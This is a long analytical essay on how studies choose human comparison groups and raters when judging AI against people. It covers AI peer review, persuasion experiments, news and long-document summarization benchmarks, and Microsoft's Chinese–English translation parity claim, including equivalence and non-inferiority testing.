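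*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections from several critics. One is that almost all of the papers were quantitative, and this limits how widely the result applies. Another is that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects, and this further weakens their verdicts. The objection that a language model had drawn up the areas for judging matters less, because neither the overall ranking nor the error count depends on those areas.

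King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, or how relying on AI reviews would affect a field. They also did not test whether AI reviews help editors decide what to publish, which is much of what journals want from a reviewer. They disclosed their role in creating and running rapidPeer as a conflict of interest.

Stronger human comparison groups do not always do better against AI. In another 2026 comparison, on 119 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*, ordinary unpaid reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. The two studies used different AI models and measures of quality, and these differences probably mattered more than whether the reviewers were unpaid or well paid.

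### Debate champions and canvassers

Pay, preparation and practice varied more widely in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

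| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
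| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid research, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policy proposals they expected to argue best. All groups except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, and no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

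Most of the rows differ in both skill and working conditions, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. The coached debaters are more informative because they were the same people as before. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

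Restricting the AI made a much bigger difference. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, this number strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

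Typing was therefore also a working condition, perhaps the most important one. A debater speaking at 150 words a minute would say almost 240 words in those 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to text, and the same lead may not hold in a televised debate or on a doorstep.

In another of their experiments, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders'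 effect was no longer detectable.

### The person available or people at their best

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash at midnight could not have called a leading dermatologist instead. In *The Best Available Human Standard* (October 2023), the management professor Ethan Mollick proposed that such cases should compare the best AI a person can use at that time and place with the best human who is actually able to help. According to Turner, Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, similarly wants to compare AI peer review with the work of the median reviewer, who is tired, busy and unpaid. Collins adds that people who discuss replacing doctors with AI tend to picture an ideal doctor and forget how much real ones vary.

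Under this standard, the question is whether a particular person should use the AI now, and the answer can differ between two people with the same problem. The comparison by Ayers and colleagues used the right humans for someone whose only other option is to post on Reddit, but not for someone who can message their own doctor. The AI in that comparison is also long out of date. The Microsoft study fits few real choices, because hardly any patient has to choose between an AI system and a doctor who isn't allowed to look anything up. The doctor available to the patient may well be using AI too.

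Testing people at their best serves a different purpose, which is to find out whether AI has overtaken human ability at a task. Beating people who are rushed or badly equipped cannot show this, because they might have won under better conditions. The answer also matters in practice, since employers can change the conditions. A journal that finds AI reviews better than its own could replace its reviewers or start paying them. King and Worthington's results suggest that paying reviewers would not be enough for them to match AI on feedback to authors, and the coaching experiment suggests that coaching would not be enough for people to match it at persuasion by text.

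An AI system that beats people at their best would usually also beat ordinary people doing the same job. King and Worthington therefore largely answer Bloom's question too, but not completely, because journal reviewers also advise on publication and rapidPeer told its reviewers not to focus on that. A loss implies much less, because an AI system that loses to a world champion who was paid for 16 hours of research may still be more persuasive than any volunteer a small charity can find.

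The comparison should also use the AI that people have available. Claude ran at its highest reasoning setting in both of King and Worthington's conditions, and in one it also had a specially written prompt and web access. An author who pastes a draft into a free chatbot may get a much weaker review.

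## Which human summary the machine has to beat

Researchers comparing AI summaries with human ones have usually taken the human summaries from existing collections rather than asking someone to write them. For years the most popular collections consisted of text that journalists had written for other purposes.

### Highlights and opening sentences

The two standard collections of news summaries were CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. In CNN/DailyMail, the "summary" of an article is the bullet-point highlights that the website published with it. In XSUM, it is the bolded opening of a BBC article, which the standard version of the collection removes from the article text. Because these summaries already existed, the makers could gather hundreds of thousands of examples, enough to train software as well as test it.

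These texts can make odd summaries. One CNN/DailyMail reference, for an article about a £140,000 handbag, begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store". The reference names the maker, Hermès, only in its last sentence, which is about celebrities who like the brand. Visitors to the website would have seen the headline first, but a rater sees only the highlights.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate these references alongside the output of ten language models and two older systems. Three workers judged whether the article supported each summary (faithfulness) and rated the summary's coherence and relevance. The XSUM references scored 0.37 for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the smallest version of GPT-3 scored lower, and the best model scored 0.97. The CNN/DailyMail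 references scored 0.84, but most of the models still scored higher.

Much of the low score probably comes from the way XSUM was put together, so it does not show that BBC journalists misreport most of their stories. If only the opening sentence gives a man's age, removing that sentence also removes the evidence for the age.

Poor references also made the systems that learned from them write less faithful summaries. The two older systems, which had been trained on such references, scored only 0.57 and 0.58 for faithfulness on XSUM. The best model's score dropped from 0.97 to 0.77 when its prompt included five XSUM references as examples.

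Poor references also made automatic scoring less reliable. A program called ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with the reference. On XSUM, crowd workers tended to rate systems with higher ROUGE scores as slightly less faithful (a rank correlation of −0.27). The correlation became much more positive when Zhang and colleagues used better references. Translation researchers had earlier found that their automatic scores depended on the reference translations in the same way. Even two reasonable references can produce different rankings. *Not too long do read* (2025) scored very short summaries of research papers by their similarity to a reference. Human authors came first on three similarity measures when the reference was another researcher's summary, but the results changed when the reference was the paper's abstract.

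### Freelance writers and a draw

For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers who had experience with writing such as blog posts and product descriptions and had done best in a trial round. They asked the writers to summarize each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and paid them $4 an article for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work. Crowd workers rated a sample of these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, far higher than XSUM's reference summaries.

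The researchers compared the writers' summaries with those of Instruct Davinci, a long-obsolete version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Length can sway raters, so they matched the summaries for length. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so they had to ask for 25 words to get about 50. In the final comparison, the model's summaries averaged 52.0 words and the writers' averaged 53.2.

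Six raters then compared the same 100 pairs. Overall, they preferred the model and the writers equally often, and they found the writers' summary more informative in 51.1% of cases. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters, was only 0.07 for overall preference, compared with 0.32 for which summary contained more facts.

An agreement of 0.07 could mean that the raters saw little difference and more or less guessed, or that they had firm but opposite tastes. Suppose three raters choose the model's summary in 80 of 100 pairs, and the other three choose the writer's in 80 of 100. Each side gets 300 of the 600 votes, and the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Yet each rater has a clear preference, because someone guessing at random would almost never pick the same side 80 times. Distinguishing the two cases requires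 looking at each rater's choices separately.

Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters had stable preferences that differed from one another. The summaries differed in style. The stretches of text that the model copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, while the writers' averaged 2.1. One rater, who had also been one of the writers, rephrased a lot in their own summaries but chose the model's in 57 of 100 pairs. The researchers found this gap intriguing, though it could also be due to chance.

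The result is a real tie for a publisher who must send everyone the same newsletter. A reader with strong preferences would still be better off with one of the two, but the average doesn't show which.

### The summaries behind "almost dead"

In September 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan reported in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that raters preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human ones in all five tasks tested: summarizing single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. They also looked at 100 recent summarization papers and concluded that about 70% of them, which mainly proposed new methods for the standard datasets, were a kind of research that was no longer needed.

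An important strength of the study was that all its source texts were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the human summaries. But Pu and colleagues built their collections the same way as older ones, so they got the same kinds of text. The human summary of one CNN broadcast was a string of headlines such as "Families Desperately Wait For News Of Missing Loved Ones In Turkey". To make the "human" summaries in Chinese, the researchers put the English references, which were website text, through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the result.

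For each task, two graduate students picked the better summary in each pair for 50 items. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.56. They might understandably prefer GPT-4's full sentences to a list of headlines, but that preference is little evidence of how GPT-4 compares with a person who sets out to write a good summary.

The researchers also had people count the sentences with hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in GPT-4's summaries and the human ones. They found 43 in GPT-4's and 151 in the human ones. These counts include statements that conflict with the source and statements that merely add something to it. The percentages that Pu and colleagues give for each type make it possible to separate them:

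| Task | GPT-4, all | GPT-4, conflicts with source only | Human, all | Human, conflicts with source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 8 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Group of news articles | 5 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Computer code | 9 | 6 | 46 | 5 |

The human summaries of code have five times as many errors as GPT-4's if additions count as errors, but slightly fewer if they don't. Across all tasks, excluding additions lowers the human total from 3.5 times GPT-4's to 1.7 times. GPT-4 still looks more accurate overall, especially on groups of articles, but most of its apparent advantage depends on treating every addition as a mistake. The counts do not show how many of the additions were true.

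Pu and colleagues themselves wrote that future reference summaries would have to come from human experts. Their evidence supports the claim that 2023 models had surpassed the old reference summaries, but not that they had matched good human writers.

### Novels, laws and research papers

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues answered in June 2026 with a much larger study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which found human summaries clearly ahead. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five collections, mostly of long or specialized documents. Three crowd workers rated each of 1,820 sets of summaries. Each set contained the human summary and one from each model, in random order, and the raters did not know that any of them was human.

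The raters first scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six from worst to best, without ties. The human summary ranked above a model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

These human summaries were a better comparison than website highlights. They included editors' synopses, official summaries of European laws and researchers' abstracts of their own papers. But a model might have seen them in training, and their writers had not worked from the instructions the models received. So Liu and colleagues also gathered 120 new summaries, 24 for each collection.

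The new writers were neither professional summarizers nor specialists in the subjects. They were 81 crowd workers from Prolific, selected by the same criteria as the raters, which included a university education and a high level in the language. They received the same detailed instructions as the models and had up to two hours per summary, about eight times as long as the freelancers of 2023 were expected to need. They could look things up but could not use AI. The table shows how far the human summaries were ahead of the average model, in points on the five-point scale for informativeness:

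| Source document | Original human summary | Lead of the original | Lead of the crowd workers' summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novel | Editor's synopsis | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Research paper | News article for the public | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Several news articles on one event | Combined summary | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Video of a conference talk | Abstract of the paper | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| European Union law | Official summary | 0.45 | 0.51 |

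Using the crowd workers' summaries also increased the human lead in faithfulness on all five collections. Liu and colleagues think the original summaries had hidden part of this lead because the models may have been familiar with them. A simpler explanation is that the crowd workers followed instructions that closely matched the rubric, whereas a journalist writing about a research paper has other aims. The increases are small, at most 0.09 points, and are based on 24 documents per collection.

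Some workers may have ignored the ban on AI, as crowd workers in earlier studies did. This would probably have reduced the human lead. At least some of the writers probably also skimmed the novels. According to the instructions, a novel may be over 100,000 characters long, and reading one that long in two hours would mean getting through more than 800 characters a minute, with no time left to write. The raters who had to check the summaries against the novel may have skimmed too.

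The raters agreed far more than Zhang and colleagues' raters did, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every score, partly because of how the researchers chose them. Five experts, one for each collection, first scored 20 sets of summaries. Of the 787 crowd workers who took a test on these sets, only the 167 whose scores were similar enough to the expert's could take part, and the researchers later removed people whose scores drifted too far from the other raters'. This screening is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also excludes careful ones with different tastes. The results therefore show what people who share an expert's standards think of the summaries, and a random group of readers might agree less.

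Results were similar when the five language models acted as judges. Excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries, they ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons, so AI judges evidently do not always favour AI text.

### Why one preference hides what separate scores show

The human summaries led because of their content. Across the five collections, they scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, which here means how well organized and readable a summary is, GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones. Conciseness scores did not differ significantly between human and model summaries, except for Gemini's.

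Liu and colleagues argue that this pattern helps explain the earlier results in favour of AI, because a rater who gives a single overall preference has to weigh content against form. Suppose a human summary scores 4.5 for content and 3.5 for form, and a model's scores 4.0 and 4.5. If both count equally, the model wins by 4.25 to 4.0. If content counts three times as much as form, the human wins by 4.25 to 4.125. Two raters can therefore agree on every score and still prefer different summaries, and their choices alone don't show why. Raters in a hurry also tend to give form too much weight, because a clumsy sentence is obvious at once, but noticing that a summary has left out a key exception in a law requires reading the law.

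This cannot be the whole reason the studies disagree, since the raters in the 2026 study also ranked the human summaries first overall. They had first scored four qualities, two of them about content, which may have led them to give content more weight. If some raters had given only an overall ranking, the study would have shown how much the extra questions mattered.

Document length probably mattered as well. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and had the AI judges compare the summaries. The human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models were very slightly ahead for the shortest papers but behind for the longest. Zhang and colleagues had used single news articles, which are short. The 2026 study included no such task, so its results are compatible with a draw, or even a win for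 AI, on ordinary news stories.

### When added context counts as an error

A science journalist who summarizes a paper about a rare disease may add how many people have it. If the paper does not give the number, a checker who has only the paper will call the statement unsupported, even if it is correct. Language models tend to stay closer to the source, so checking summaries only against the paper penalizes them less.

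Liu and colleagues measured the effect with four programs that split a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each. When the programs could use only the source document, human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries on four of the five collections. On the fifth, a collection of research papers, human summaries scored 0.689, below all five models, which averaged 0.741. When the programs could also search the web, the human score on the research papers rose to about the level of the other collections, and human summaries scored higher on average than the models' in all five.

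The web search may have helped the human summaries too much. The human summary of each research paper was a published news article, so a search could find that article, or another based on the same press release, and it could be counted as independent evidence. The true result for these papers probably lies between the results from the two versions of the test. All four programs also relied on GPT-5.4, one of the models in the comparison. Checking claims one at a time can also miss problems with the summary as a whole, such as a tendency to overgeneralize.

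Whether added context is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Someone reading about medical research in a newspaper usually benefits from it, but a lawyer who asks what a contract says does not want facts from elsewhere, even true ones. For four of the five collections, the models were instructed to add nothing. They were invited to explain technical terms only for the research papers, which was the only collection where the choice of evidence reversed the result.

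As an illustration, Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of the study itself, and marked eight errors in the results. Most are clear mistakes, such as "eight metrics" where the paper has seven, but one is more debatable. Gemini wrote that letting models judge their own summaries mainly inflated their scores for informativeness and faithfulness, and the researchers corrected this to coherence and conciseness. But in their own figures, the human lead shrank most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. Gemini's version seems closer to the data than the correction, so even researchers checking a summary of their own paper can mark a defensible statement as an error.

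The study tested general-purpose models with one main prompt per collection. Asking a model to list the key claims before writing, or to correct its own draft, only slightly reduced the human lead in content. The collections contained no conversations, computer code or medical notes. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the peer reviews in King and Worthington's study, is a newer version of one of the models tested.

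### Specialists writing for specialists

Experts can notice shortcomings that a general reader would miss. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), the experts who rated the summaries also wrote the human ones. Ten headache specialists, with an average of about 22 years' medical experience, each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with references and without using AI. Three language models answered the same questions using a program that found and condensed abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for each of five questions, but never their own.

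The specialists chose among four summaries in each of 50 cases. They preferred the expert's in 26 cases (52%), compared with about 25% expected by chance, and chose it nearly twice as often as the summary by the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet. They also correctly guessed which summary an expert had written in 32 cases (64%), again compared with 25% for random guessing. In 16 of the 18 cases where they guessed wrong, they picked the summary by Sonnet or GPT-4o.

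However, the expert summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness and Sonnet's 9.12, and both averaged 9.52 for conciseness. The largest difference was in usefulness, where the experts averaged 8.14 and Sonnet 7.34 (p = 0.057). None of the four differences was statistically significant, but with only 50 ratings, this is weak evidence of equality. The rubric also made it hard for a summary to stand out. On every criterion except usefulness, summaries started with ten points and lost one for each flaw, so a flawless summary could not gain points for insight.

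The specialists commented on qualities that the scores left out. They valued up-to-date guidelines, references to the most important trials, and judgment about how to treat a patient. One wrote that an expert's summary seemed to "help readers interpret the data as a clinician". They complained that AI summaries strung together sentences from their sources, gave doses that nobody uses in practice, or were presented as systematic reviews. Some took spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author. Separate scores are more informative than a single preference only if they cover what readers care about. Here, the overall preference reflected something that three of the four scores did not.

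Lozano and colleagues list as limits that the study used only ten questions and that the AI summaries date from early 2025. Each question had just one human summary, so its quality depended on a single person. The specialists could draw on full papers and their own experience, while the models worked from abstracts. The study shows that experienced specialists outperformed the models of that time with this search program, but it cannot show how specialists would compare with a system from late 2026.

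### Civil servants doing their own job

An Australian government trial had a good human comparison group but a poor choice of model. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator. The task was to summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, noting any mention of ASIC, recommendations or more regulation. According to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, ten ASIC employees of varying seniority and Meta's Llama2-70B model summarized five submissions from similar prompts.

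Five other employees marked the summaries without being told that AI was involved, though three later said they had suspected it. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reported that the human summaries got 61 of 75 points (81%) and the AI's got 35 (47%). The AI did worse on every criterion. Its best result was 10 out of 15 for coherence and consistency, according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, and it was weakest at finding the references to ASIC in a long document. The AI came closer to people in form than in content, as in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues.

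The assessors also thought that the AI summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check the facts and because the original submissions were sometimes clearer. This finding is more useful to an employer than the score, since a summary that the reader has to check against the source saves little time.

The trial tells us almost nothing about current AI. According to Information Age, the testers spent only one week improving the model and its prompts. In its report, quoted by Johnson (2024) in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI*, Amazon warned that it had tested "one particular AI model (Llama2-70B) at one point in time" and that better models had come out during the trial. The design is still worth copying with a newer model, because it used the organization's own documents and the people who would otherwise do the work.

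Few organizations have to choose between a summary written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) offered readers three versions of a research abstract, and 45% preferred the one written by a human and edited by a language model. The purely human and purely AI versions got 27–28% each. This result would fit the idea that people are better at content and models at form. But the preference was strongest, at 55%, in the group that was told who had written each version, so some readers may have liked the idea of a person and a machine working together.

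## Who rates a translation, and how much of it they see

Raters' verdicts on which of two translations is better depend on their training and on how much of the text they see, as a long dispute over translated news has shown. Agreement might still be easier than it is for summaries, since a translation should convey everything in the original, while a summary has to leave things out and readers with different interests may prefer different ones.

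### Microsoft's claim

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its software had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, considered two definitions of parity. The first is met if a bilingual person judges the machine's translation equivalent to a human one. The researchers used the second, which requires only that there be no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and human translations. They pointed out that a system can meet this definition and still make mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

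The raters were bilingual crowd workers. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Three workers scored each translation. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations and dropped workers who failed to notice them. Because some people give higher scores than others, the researchers also converted each score into standard deviations above or below that worker's average.

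The test included three human translations. Microsoft had ordered two of them, one translated from scratch and one that people made by correcting the output of Google Translate. The third came with the test set, which was from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which hosts a yearly translation competition.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch | 68.5 |
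| Google's output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system in WMT's 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's system was level with the translation from scratch and significantly better than the other two. To its credit, the company based its claim on the strongest of the three human translations. If it had compared the system only with WMT's translation, it could have claimed that the system was far better than people.

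These averages pool three rounds in which nearly the same workers rated the same sentences. Three further rounds used new sentences, and in all of them the human translation from scratch scored above Microsoft's best system. The human translation was ahead in five of the six rounds, but its lead was never statistically significant. Each round had only about 600 scores per system, so a small difference could easily have gone undetected. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the rounds that used new sentences because doing so might have distorted the standardized scores.

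### Changing one thing at a time

Microsoft published its translations and scores, so other researchers could check the claim. *Attaining the Unattainable* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of different raters and source texts. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined these results with experiments on whole documents and on a second human translation.

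To compare raters, the researchers asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank three translations of 299 sentences: Microsoft's from-scratch human translation, Microsoft's machine translation and Google's machine translation. The raters could see the source sentences before and after each one. The rankings were converted into scores with a statistical method for ranking players by wins and losses. The human translation led Microsoft's machine translation by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the language-technology researchers, but only the lead among the professionals was statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, though both figures are low.

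Läubli and colleagues conclude that people without training in translation overlook subtle differences. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Both groups ranked the human translation first, and the fact that its lead was statistically significant in only one group does not show that the groups differ. One of the two professionals was a native speaker of English, while all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, so language background may explain part of the gap.

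The next experiment varied how much text the raters saw. Professional translators compared human and machine translations of either single sentences or whole news articles, and chose the more accurate one or called a tie.

| What the translators saw | Judgments | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 208 | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole documents | 200 | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

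The translators had no significant preference when they rated single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human version when they rated whole documents. In one article, for example, Microsoft's system called an event in Hong Kong the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees both sentences will notice that one of the names must be wrong, but a rater who sees only the second may miss the error unless they check the Chinese closely.

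Other raters saw only the English text and judged how well it read. They preferred the human translation even on single sentences, by 106 judgments to 66. Microsoft had asked its raters to score only accuracy on a slider, so they could not give a translation credit for better English alone.

A third change was to separate the source sentences by original language. Only half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences in the test set were originally written in Chinese. WMT had translated the other half from English, and Microsoft's translators and software then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences originally written in Chinese did use a more varied vocabulary. The five raters significantly preferred the human translation of those sentences, while the machine was slightly but not significantly ahead on the sentences that had started in English.

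Human translations back into English could also be poor. One original sentence read "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The human translation was "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professionals preferred the machine translation, "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Toral and colleagues suspect that inexperienced translators produced some of the human translations, or that people had merely corrected machine output.

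The most convincing evidence comes from Microsoft's own scores. Toral and colleagues reanalysed them using only the sentences first written in Chinese, the kind of text the system was supposed to translate. Even though the crowd workers saw only single sentences, they had scored the human translation of this text significantly higher than the machine's, by about five points out of 100.

### A second human translation

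For the articles written in Chinese, Läubli and colleagues ordered another professional translation from a different company, which had a native English speaker edit it. Translators comparing whole documents for accuracy preferred Microsoft's human translation in 64% of judgments and the new one in 27%, so by Microsoft's definition the new human translation did not reach human parity. Microsoft's machine translation also fell short of its human one, but by a smaller margin, 37% to 52%.

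The second human translation clearly beat the machine on fluency. On accuracy, the translators preferred it by 50% to 41% for whole documents, which is not a significant difference, and by 46.6% to 34.6% for single sentences. Läubli and colleagues also report the single-sentence difference as not significant, but it amounts to about 194 judgments against 144, which would be significant by the test they use elsewhere (p ≈ 0.008).

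Seeing the whole document did not increase the human lead in accuracy for this translation, but other evidence supports rating whole documents. At WMT in 2018, a system translating from English into Czech significantly outscored the human translation. A year later, when the test used only original source texts and raters saw context, the human translation was significantly better than the same system. Läubli and colleagues report that the human lead there was 11–22% on isolated passages and 39% on whole documents.

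To see what kinds of mistakes lay behind the preferences, a bilingual member of the team marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which. The table counts the sentences that contain each type of error:

| Type of error | Microsoft's human translation | Second human translation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
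| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Total, including other types | 129 | 177 | 237 |
| Sentences with at least one error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The machine translation had the most errors overall, but it left out fewer words than the second human translation, whose editor had apparently cut content to make the English smoother. Those cuts also explain why translators found the second human translation less accurate.

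Error counts depend heavily on who counts. Microsoft had checked 500 sentences by its best system and found incorrect words in 7.6% of them. Läubli and colleagues used nearly the same categories and found incorrect words in 57%, or in 32% if only errors of meaning count. The samples differed, since Microsoft's included easier sentences originally written in English, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The comparison between the three columns is more reliable than any single number, because the same person marked all of them.

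Few people took part in these experiments. Five raters did the rankings, four judged documents in each condition, and one marked the errors. The researchers discarded the sentence ratings of two translators who had seen some of the same texts as documents, so the 49.5% figure comes from only two people. All of the texts were news, translated in one direction. Läubli and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their experiments refute Microsoft's claim for original Chinese news, because several methods led to the same answer, but they are too small to measure exactly how much each change mattered.

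*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reports similar checks of three claims from WMT's 2019 competition, with mixed results. From English into Russian, the human translation was significantly better, and non-translators preferred it about as strongly as translators did. From English into German, WMT had found the machine translation better than the human one, but Toral found no significant difference.

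The German-to-English comparison included two human translations. Two professional translators rated the machine translation equal to one and clearly worse than the other. A third rater, who was not a translator, preferred the machine translation to both, choosing it 66% of the time against 19% for the version the professionals liked best. Whether the machine translation was rated worse than, equal to or better than a human one therefore depended on the rater and on which human translation it was compared with.

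WMT's raters had judged these English texts using the weaker human translation as the reference. The stronger human translation differed more from that reference in wording than the machine translation did, which may have lowered its score. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers also gave lower rankings to human translations that departed from the reference, and favoured literal machine translations.

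### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

In the test with single sentences, translators expressed a preference in 189 judgments, and 86 of these, or 45.5%, favoured the human version. The 95% confidence interval for that share is:

0.455 ± 1.96 × √(0.455 × 0.545 / 189) = 0.455 ± 0.071

The true share could thus be between roughly 38% and 53%. That range is consistent with no preference, a slight preference for the human translation, or a strong preference for the machine translation.

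Suppose that translators really do prefer the human version in 55% of untied judgments. A study with 189 such judgments would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To find it 80% of the time, researchers would need this many:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, 0.84 to the 80% chance of success, and 0.05 is the distance between 55% and an even split. The required number grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. Under Microsoft's definition of parity, a company is therefore more likely to achieve parity if it runs a small study with inattentive raters. Microsoft did not do this, and collected more than 1,800 scores for each system in the pooled rounds, though these covered only about 200 sentences.

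The stricter rule, ruling out any gap large enough to matter, is called an equivalence test. Researchers set a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie within that margin in either direction. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end at the 5% level. A non-inferiority test checks only that the machine is not worse by more than the margin, so a machine that is much better than people also passes.

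With a margin of five percentage points, an equivalent machine must win between 45% and 55% of untied judgments, and a non-inferior one at least 45%. None of the studies ran these tests, but their published counts are enough to do so:

| Comparison | Machine's share of untied judgments | 90% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, single sentences | 54.5% | 48.5–60.5% | Yes | No |
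| Chinese–English, whole documents | 41.6% | 35.5–47.7% | No | No |
| English–German, rated by translators | 48.6% | 44.7–52.6% | Narrowly no | Narrowly no |

The first two rows compare the same system with the same human translation, and the machine passes the non-inferiority test only when the translators see isolated sentences. A stricter statistical test therefore cannot make up for a poor choice of what to show the raters. Toral's finding of parity, in the third row, just misses the margin. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every judgment as independent, although several people rated the same texts.

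Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that the machine passes. Ideally, it reflects how much a difference would matter to the people who use the translations. A website that wants its hotel reviews in 20 languages might accept a 60 to 40 reader preference for human versions, while a publisher of legal contracts might not accept 51 to 49.

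When medical researchers run a non-inferiority test to compare a new drug with an established one, they often set the margin at a fraction of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. An equivalent margin for Microsoft's study could be half of the human translation's lead over the previous year's best system. That lead was 6.2 points on the slider, so the margin would be 3.1.

Another option is to let the machine differ from a human translator by as much as two translators differ from each other. A single weak human translation can make this standard far too generous. In untied judgments of whole documents, translators preferred Microsoft's human version to the second company's by 70 to 30. With a margin of 20 points, the machine would count as non-inferior to Microsoft's human version, even though translators significantly preferred the human version.

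Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If the machine and the human are equally good, a study needs about 620 untied judgments for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a five-point margin, and about 860 for the same chance of showing equivalence. With a two-point margin, showing equivalence takes more than 5,000.

### Current models and professional translators

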